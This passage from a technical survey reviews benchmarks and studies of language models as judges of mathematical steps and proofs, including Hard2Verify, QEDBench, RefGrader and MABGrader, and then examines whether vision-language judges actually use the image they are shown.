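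Every marker did worse as the problems got harder. OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) did best, with a balanced F1 of 93.2 on GSM8K and 82.4 on Omni-MATH. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 79.2 to 53.5. Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model from November 2024, fell from 70.8 to 21.0.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues suspect that process reward models are weak partly because of their training labels. Math-Shepherd, for instance, was trained on automatic labels that rate a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. A wrong step therefore gets credit if the solver still reaches the right answer, which happens often on hard problems. A model they trained on human step labels averaged 56.5, compared with 42.1 for the best of the other process reward models.

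### Hard2Verify

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 recent problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a university competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions. The researchers removed solutions with degenerate text or only a few long, dense steps, which left 200. Most of the questions (78.5%) are open-ended, so a marker can't rely on knowing the answer.

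Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They took an average of 90 minutes to grade each solution, which then went through three rounds of review. They marked 780 steps wrong, including every step that depended on an earlier wrong one.

That rule strongly affects the labels. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout. Each of the other 158 has one first error, so 622 of the 780 wrong steps, or 80%, follow an earlier wrong step in the same solution. Labelling every step therefore mostly means finding the first error and tracing which later steps depend on it.

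The table gives results for some of the 29 markers tested. The middle columns are for labelling every step, and the last column is for naming the first error.

| Marker | Released | Right steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
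| o3 | April 2025 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | January 2025 | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The markers differ almost entirely in how often they accept wrong steps. All seven passed at least 88% of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they flagged ranged from 10% to 79%. In the first-error task, Llama-3.3-70B located the error in only 2 of the 158 faulty solutions, although it had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench.

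Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had the best-known fall. It scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task here. The second figure is less certain than it looks. Its underlying rates fit 10 of 18 sound solutions and 23 of 82 faulty ones, so it seems to rest on only half of the benchmark. (The researchers used 100 solutions to choose thresholds for the process reward models.)

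A marker that tossed a coin to decide whether a solution was faulty, and then picked one of its nine or so steps at random, would locate only about 5% of the errors and have a balanced F1 of around 10. Pandit and colleagues wrongly put random guessing at 50 for this task, and so describe 37.3 as well below it.

The prompt also affects how well a model finds the first error, and the better prompt depends on the model. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step and then took the first one it marked wrong, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B by nearly twelve.

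### Why the scores fell

Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in at least three ways that could lower scores: harder mathematics, subtler errors and a stricter standard.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from ProcessBench, where scores fall from GSM8K to Omni-MATH under the same annotation rules. An average like 78.3 includes easy problems, so scores were likely to drop on a benchmark without them. Harder problems also have longer solutions, which makes it harder to locate the error.

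Hard2Verify shows the effect of the solver more directly, because three models attempted the same problems and the same rules applied to all of them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Zhou, Xu and colleagues likewise found that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch. But only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely right, so its errors may have been easier to catch partly because there were so many.

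The stricter standard requires each step to be supported as well as true. If a step cited a theorem, the annotators had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025) passed it without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of leniency in Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, so the two standards differ only in degree.

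However, the markers never received the annotators' full standard. They were asked whether each step was correct and consistent with the earlier ones, but their prompt didn't mention unsupported claims. The annotators also marked the last step wrong if a proof left out a case altogether, a rule the markers had no way to know. Some apparent misses may therefore be due to the different instructions.

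These comparisons can't show how much each cause contributes to the fall. Measuring the effect of the standard would require labelling the same solutions under both sets of rules. Many process reward models have a further disadvantage because they learned to predict whether a step leads to a correct short answer, and most of these problems don't have short answers.

### More computation and self-checking

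Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of giving a marker more computation. Letting it reason for longer helped a lot. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b's score for labelling every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 improved by about 12% of its starting score. Running gpt-oss-20b up to 16 times at the lowest setting and taking a majority vote on each step had almost no effect.

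They conclude that step marking benefits from longer reasoning but not from parallel attempts. The problem may be the vote used to combine the attempts. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined several models' verdicts on the same benchmark and found that majority voting flagged only 38% to 63% of wrong steps, because the models rarely flagged exactly the same ones. Flagging a step if any model objected worked much better. When markers err mostly by missing wrong steps, a majority vote discards many of their correct flags.

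Wang and colleagues also had the models debate their findings before giving a final verdict. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored 67 to 69 separately and 82.3 after a debate. This cost $12 for the whole benchmark, compared with $79 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7. Debate beat simple pooling in only four of six panels, so most of the gain came from having several independent readings.

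The results on self-checking are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the right steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in other models', which Pandit and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to find.

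Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is easier than solving. For most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly in its own solution was higher than the share it had written correctly. This test is very easy to pass. If a model accepts every step, the two shares are equal, because it agrees with the annotators only on the steps that are right. It appears better at checking if it rejects just a few wrong steps and even fewer right ones.

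### Later judges on Hard2Verify

Wang and colleagues tested models from early 2026, asking each to list specific defects and rate how serious they were. These are the scores for labelling every step, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge | Released | Wrong steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.8% | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 62.5% | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
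| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 59.4% | 71.2 ± 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 56.5% | 69.5 ± 3.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the prompts were different. Wang and colleagues told judges to discard any criticism they couldn't tie to a specific claim, so the judges probably raised fewer flags. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 65 to 69, compared with 74.6 in the original study.

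With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8 seven months earlier. Scores may have levelled off because much of the remaining disagreement is about how much support a step needs, which the prompt doesn't specify. Step marking remains unsolved, since GPT-5.4 scored only 61.8 on DeltaBench, a set of 1,226 long reasoning traces that also covers coding and science.

Specific criticism can still help a solver. Wang and colleagues had a panel of judges mark 1,920 attempts by Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model, at a 2026 mathematics competition. The panel flagged 877 attempts, and the model retried those problems. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

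### Pseudo-formalisation

A long proof is hard to check partly because each step may rely on definitions and results from much earlier. Formal languages such as Lean solve this by making every dependency explicit, so that a program can check the proof, but translating research mathematics into them can take months or years. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a compromise. A language model rewrites the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, but as a set of self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The method then works as follows:

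1. The model compares each block with the original proof and rewrites the proof if the meaning has changed, with up to three attempts in all.
2. It checks each block in a separate call, assuming that any earlier results the block uses are correct.
3. A final call, the calibrator, receives the original steps, the rewritten proof and the list of suspected errors. It decides which errors were really in the original, looks for any that the block checks missed, and labels each original step.

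Hard2Verify requires a step to be marked wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong result. The block checks can't flag these steps because they take earlier results as given, so the calibrator also has to mark them wrong.

In one olympiad solution, an early proposition shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma wrongly infers from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The model detected the error when the lemma and the proposition were in the same block.

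Barkallah and colleagues compare this method with a direct judge that labels all the steps in one call. They report precision and recall (the share of wrong steps that the method flagged). Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) and ran up to eight times, flagging a step if any run flagged it. Barkallah and colleagues credit *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) with showing the value of this strict rule. That paper had already used Hard2Verify to test verdicts on whole proofs.

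On Hard2Verify, the two methods each found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. Pseudo-formalisation raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof, so its advantage there was in precision.

The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Each method had to name the faulty theorem or lemma. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors and raised fewer flags that matched none of them, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. The measured precision is a lower bound, since the authors may not have noticed or disclosed every error. The measured recall may be too high, because a method gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection is mistaken.

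A smaller test also required the right reason for each error. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems from the First Proof project. Expert referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. In a single run with GPT-5.5 (2026), pseudo-formalisation had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct judge. The difference in recall is about three errors, too few to establish how large the advantage is.

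Pseudo-formalisation also needs far more computation, with about ten block checks per Hard2Verify solution in each run. Extra calls alone don't explain its advantage. When Barkallah and colleagues checked each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution in view, they needed about 56 calls to reach the recall that the direct judge achieved with one.

The calibrator was essential. When it had to accept every suspected error and only match each one to a step, the method did worse than the direct judge, which means that many of the suspected errors must have been false alarms. Part of the calibrator's contribution may come from its instructions to reject important claims that lack justification but allow routine omissions. The direct judge used the original Hard2Verify prompt, which contains neither instruction. Giving the direct judge the same instructions would show how much of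 the gain comes from the blocks.

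## Grading whole mathematical proofs

To grade a whole proof, an examiner has to judge each step and decide how much each error matters, which depends on what the proof still establishes without the faulty step. Olympiad examiners mark from 0 to 7, using a rubric for each problem that lists the partial results worth points. Luong and colleagues note that most solutions get either 5 to 7 points, because they are essentially right, or 0 to 2, because they leave the problem unsolved.

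One problem in the benchmark is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found that only g(x) = 5x works, and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, so a grader that checks only the final answer would give full credit. An olympiad examiner would give few points or none, because o3 considered only functions of the form ax + b, and the hard part is ruling out all the others.

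Unlike an answer matcher, a proof grader must judge whether the argument covers every case, whether it leaves out a justification the reader needs, whether an unfamiliar approach is valid, and how many points an unfinished proof deserves. Luong and colleagues built both kinds of grader on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The answer matcher disagreed with human experts on only 9 of 800 solutions. For proofs, the researchers based all their main results on human grades.

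### Judges and experts on university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 experts worked on problems in their own fields and spent over 1,000 hours grading. They gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows only minor gaps in the write-up. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

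The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but many of its verdicts on individual proofs were wrong. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the pass rates and error rates that Gonzalez and colleagues published.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong verdicts |
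|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18% |

A judge that passed every proof would be wrong on 32% of them. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest of the seven judges, avoids fewer than half of those errors.

The judges' average scores were also too high in some fields and too low in others. Relative to the experts, the largest overestimate in any one field was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's and Llama's were both in combinatorics. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored proofs about algorithms slightly too low, by 0.07 and 0.05.

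Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that leave out routine steps, while models require those steps to be written out. But part of the pattern would appear even if a judge applied the same standard in every field. Many of the combinatorics proofs were flawed, which gave judges more chances to overrate them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote passing proofs for only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 100% of those on ordinary differential equations. At DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, a judge would wrongly reject more proofs than it wrongly accepted in any field where more than about 76% of the proofs are correct. Still, 0.14 is a large drop in an average score, so the judges probably do treat complex analysis differently.

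Formatting explains little of the leniency. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick favoured proofs with denser LaTeX, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX density accounted for about 3% of the variation in each case.

### Two rubrics for the same proof

Each judge in QEDBench graded the proofs twice, with different rubrics. The expert rubric accepts steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric also penalises a solver for using advanced theorems without deriving them, as an examiner might in a course that hasn't covered them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both kinds of rubric, and experts revised them.

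GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts almost equally well under both rubrics. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of rigour largely overrides the instructions, and that making prompts more detailed will bring diminishing returns.

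The experiment can't establish that, because the experts graded only with the expert rubric. A judge that faithfully followed the course-specific rubric should agree with them less. Average scores did fall, as expected, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Those drops may be too small, but checking that would require human grades under the course-specific rubric.

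### Accurate averages and unreliable single grades

Luong and colleagues' ProofAutoGrader grades olympiad proofs using a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. It can give only four scores: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for progress that the guidelines specifically mention, and 0 for anything less. The human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7. The grader's average scores for 14 solvers correlated with human averages at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that Google had developed for the olympiad, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

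Luong and colleagues also compared the individual grades on all 840 solutions by the 14 solvers. The most common disagreement was over whether a solution was "incorrect" or "partial". These grades score 0 and 1 on ProofAutoGrader's scale, so the grader can often confuse them without changing a solver's average much. But on a problem that no solver completes, this may be the only difference between solutions for it to grade.

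Other mistakes lose far more points. One problem asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The solver correctly noted that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, but then concluded that eight times this root must be at least xyzt. This doesn't follow, because 2(x + y + z + t) is at least as large as both quantities, which doesn't show which of the two is larger. The human grader gave the solution 0, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step.

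ProofAutoGrader can also be much too harsh. One solution to a geometry problem used an approach the guidelines hadn't anticipated and relied on a lemma with a missing condition. The human grader gave it 6 points because the lemma is easy to prove once that condition is added, and the rest of the solution is complete. ProofAutoGrader correctly flagged the lemma as false as stated, but gave the whole solution 0. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking when individual grades matter.

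### Deciding only whether a proof is correct

Judges do much better when they don't have to award partial credit. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs by six models on 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or had come close to selection for it, labelled each proof correct or incorrect. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each person errs independently with probability p, then

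- agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

An agreement of 90.4% therefore implies that each person is wrong about 5% of the time.

On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time in a single attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote over five. If its errors are independent of the human graders' errors, its single-attempt error rate was about 6%, close to the human rate. The errors may not be independent, because for most of the project the human graders also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether this had made the human labels agree more with o4-mini's own verdicts and found no significant change.

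These results are much better than GPT-5.2 Pro's on QEDBench, probably mainly because of the material. About 84% of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level, and its proofs come from models that are mostly older than QEDBench's solvers. The human graders also had detailed rules about which omissions to tolerate. The mix of right and wrong proofs doesn't explain the difference. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, and even if all of GPT-5's disagreements with the labels were false acceptances, it would have accepted 17% of the flawed proofs, while the newer GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% on QEDBench.

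Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether judges grade more accurately when given a reference solution. GPT-5's accuracy changed by −0.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by −2.7 and o3's by +2.8, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A reference solution seems to add little when the judge only has to find a fatal flaw.

### Partial credit, references and multi-stage grading

References and rubrics matter more for partial credit. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of olympiad solutions. One contained 385 solutions by various models from the MathArena website, from which the researchers removed most of those that scored zero. The other contained 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool of candidate problems for the olympiad.

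They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

- QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of possible grades, Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that received grade i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

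The simplest grader read the problem and the solver's attempt in one call. A second version first grouped several reference solutions by approach, then consulted the group most similar to the attempt when grading. The full method, RefGrader, added two stages that broke the matching reference into its main ideas and divided the seven points among them to make a rubric. One variant awarded points for milestones, which are intermediate results that the solver could also reach by another route.

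| Grader | MathArena QWK | MathArena average error | IMO Shortlist QWK | IMO Shortlist average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for every proof | 0 | 1.87 | 0 | 1.68 |
| One call, no reference | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference added | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| Reference and rubric | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Reference and milestone rubric | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

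On both sets, the single-call grader's average error was larger than if it had given every proof the average score. It almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that made no progress. But it distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones well, which agrees with the results from the Open Proof Corpus.

Most of the improvement came with the rubric. The reference alone raised QWK by 0.06 on MathArena, and the two rubric stages raised it by another 0.25. Averaging several runs of the single-call grader brought no consistent gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The grader can prepare the rubric once for each reference approach and reuse it for every solution that uses that approach.

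This suggests that Gonzalez and colleagues' pessimism about rubrics is too broad. They compared two rubrics that differed mainly in whether a solver could use advanced theorems, while Mahdavi and colleagues compared a problem-specific rubric with a generic scale.

### Errors planted in correct proofs

Even with a human marking scheme, judges don't match human graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) started with reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each test item, they picked a target grade at random and planted errors that should lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common type of error, at 35%, followed by misapplied theorems at 23%. Two people independently checked each of the 48 items. They gave the same grade on 58% of the items and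 were within one point of each other on 85%.

The judges graded each item with the reference solution and marking scheme, and again with neither. The table gives averages over repeated single attempts. Bias is the average number of points by which the judge was too generous.

| Grader | QWK with reference and scheme | Same grade | Bias | QWK without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people compared | 0.76 | 58% | ±0.1 | – |
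| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 38% | −0.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 29% | +1.0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 36% | +1.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 23% | +1.5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 25% | +1.9 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 17% | +3.1 | 0.04 |

No judge agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. When given the marking scheme, most judges were too generous, and GPT-4o gave over three points too many on average. Reasoning before the verdict helped a lot. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, of only 0.23.

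The reference and marking scheme helped the stronger judges, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. The design of the test may also contribute, because a proof with a planted error still looks much like the reference, and a judge that compares the two loosely will give too many points. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more than a point too generous with the reference and scheme, but about half a point too harsh without them. Solvers' own proofs usually resemble the reference less, so this problem may be smaller in ordinary grading.

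The study also has only 48 items, drawn from six problems, so a difference of a few hundredths in QWK between two judges means little.

Taking the most common grade from 16 attempts improved QWK by only about 5% in relative terms. Ospanov and colleagues got more from a method called MABGrader, in which the model first writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as judge and rates the fairness of one defence at a time. At each round t, it examines the grade with the largest value of

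- average rating so far + c√(2 ln t ÷ N)

where N is the number of times it has already examined that grade. The second term directs some attention to grades that it has rarely considered, and the constant c sets how much. Compared with the best majority vote, this raised QWK from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. As with RefGrader, changing the grading procedure helped more than repeating the same prompt.

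### Consistency and the choice of prompt

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) measured this for two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models. The models judged olympiad proofs from three datasets as right or wrong, with no reference solution or marking scheme. The researchers ran each prompt three times and defined self-consistency as the share of proofs that got the same verdict all three times.

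Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The models differed more in self-consistency, by up to about 25 points. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts on only 76.8% of the proofs. Even a judge that gave its usual verdict 92% of the time on every proof would give three matching verdicts on about 78% of them (0.92³ + 0.08³). In practice, verdicts probably change mostly on borderline proofs, where a single verdict is least informative.

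The prompt sometimes mattered more than the model. One prompt told the judge to go through the proof step by step under strict rules. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at the high reasoning setting, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working this way can miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem in an earlier step.

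The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher. Two of the datasets count a proof that scores 6 out of 7 as flawed, so some of the wrongly accepted proofs were nearly perfect. In some cases the judge repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and in others it supplied the missing argument and gave the solver credit for it.

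Better prompts can correct both habits. With one, the judge had to repair the proof, and reject it if it needed any real repair. Naik and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code search for a set of such prompts. Using 12 of them, GPT-OSS-120B identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, but with the strictest prompt alone it caught only 108. However, rejecting every proof that fails under any prompt would also reject many correct ones, since individual prompts had false rejection rates of up to 37.3%.

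A second search therefore looked for prompts that were accurate on both right and wrong proofs. The resulting method uses 12 calls with eight prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls rate it correct. On one dataset, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, enough to match or beat the frontier models there. The comparison favours the small model, because the frontier models had one call for each verdict and didn't get the new prompts. But the gains carried over to models and datasets that the search hadn't used, so they don't seem to depend on quirks of one judge.

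### Ranking models, grading a proof and certifying a result

The evidence best supports using these graders to rank solvers of clearly different ability. ProofAutoGrader's correlations come from solvers whose human-graded scores on the advanced problems range from 3% to 66%, so it could rank them roughly correctly but still fail to separate close competitors. Four of the solvers, o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 37 and 43 points out of 210, so grading one proof 7 instead of 0 could reverse the order of any two. People still need to grade the proofs when differences are that small.

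Judges can also help choose among several attempts at the same problem. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and select one. Selecting by individual verdicts or scores raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, while comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%.

A strong model's verdict on whether a single competition proof is right or wrong can be nearly as reliable as one human grader's, and it is useful for deciding which proofs a person should read first. A model's score out of 7 is much less reliable. Scoring needs a rubric for the specific problem, and even with a full marking scheme, the models in Ospanov and colleagues' study matched the human grade on at most about 41% of items. Students and contestants should be able to appeal such a grade to a person.

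None of these studies supports treating a judge's approval as proof that a result is true. On QEDBench, about 83% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed were correct according to the experts, but that figure depends on most of the submitted proofs being correct. If only one in ten attempts at a hard problem were correct and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 21% of the proofs it passed would be correct. The latest judges in these studies date from spring 2026. Newer ones may well have lower error rates, but newer solvers also make errors that are harder to find. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need a judge to assess each step, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

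## Whether a vision-language judge uses the image

Unlike a written proof, a response about a picture has to be checked against the picture. Zou and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the name of a park. One answer gives an invented name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The other correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. People preferred the second answer, but the VLM judge chose the first. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly answered that the image doesn't show the name.

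So a judge can have the image and still give a verdict that depends only on which text reads better.

### Accuracy with and without the image

The simplest test is to take the image away and see how much worse the judge gets:

- image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Zou and colleagues measured the accuracy of six judges on two benchmarks. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs on which the judge chose the answer people preferred. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers to questions about photographs, charts, mathematics and other material. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, selected because several small models got them wrong.

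| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | Reliance | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 1.0 | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 2.0 | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.5 |

No judge gained more than about 4 points from the image, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without it on one benchmark.

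A judge can sometimes grade correctly from the text alone. If it has a reference answer, as with DocScope's final answers, it doesn't need the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, withholds the image from the judge by default. Even without a reference, one of two answers may contradict itself or ignore the question. This explains why GPT-4o did fairly well without the image, but not why seeing it helped so little. GPT-4o was wrong on more than a third of the pairs without the image, and seeing it corrected a net 1% of all pairs. Some of the remaining errors may be on pairs where the better answer is a matter of taste, but probably far from all of them.

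A more serious problem is that the score compares two averages. A judge could change many verdicts when it sees the image and still score zero, if the changes introduce as many errors as they correct. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found nearly this pattern in a task where the image should make no difference. Thirteen judges, told to ignore any picture, labelled how literally a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was meant in a sentence. A picture of the meaning used in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% throughout.

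The judges weren't following the pictures' content either. When a judge's label differed between the two pictures, the change was toward the meaning shown in only 37% of cases. An image can therefore change a judge's label without giving the judge useful information. The image reliance score measures only whether the image helps on average.

### Swapped and edited images

Zou and colleagues' judges are old, and newer ones vary enormously. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score responses from 1 to 10, then score them again with a black image or an unrelated one in place of the original. A good judge should mark the response down, since it no longer fits what the judge can see. Lee and colleagues measured the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

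- share of possible fall = (original score − new score) ÷ (original score − 1), or zero if the score rose

When shown an unrelated image, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both lowered their scores by about 96% of the maximum possible reduction. The figure was 34% for OpenAI's o3 and 30% for GPT-5.1. At 30%, a response that had scored 9 out of 10 would typically still get between 6 and 7. General ability doesn't explain these differences, since GPT-5.1 and o3 are strong reasoning models.

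A black image is a less informative test because a judge can notice that the picture is missing without being able to check a claim against a real one. In this test, Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91% of the maximum and Claude Opus 4.5 by 68%. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) make the same criticism of Zou and colleagues' measure in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. In their tests, four proprietary judges changed their verdict on 77% of items when the image was blank but on only 57% when it was the wrong image.

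A more direct method is to edit the image so that a false claim becomes true. Suppose a solver misreads a bar of height 40 as 45. The researchers redraw the bar at 45 and leave the solver's text alone. A judge that checks the text against the chart should now change its verdict. Some verdicts might change after any alteration to the file, so the measure subtracts those:

- grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

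Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a judge with a low grounding score may be ignoring the image, or may be using it but failing to detect the edit. They therefore recommend a second test on the original image, where the judge must score a correct solution above a copy with one false visual claim. Ties count as failures, so a judge that can't see the image should pass at most about half the time.

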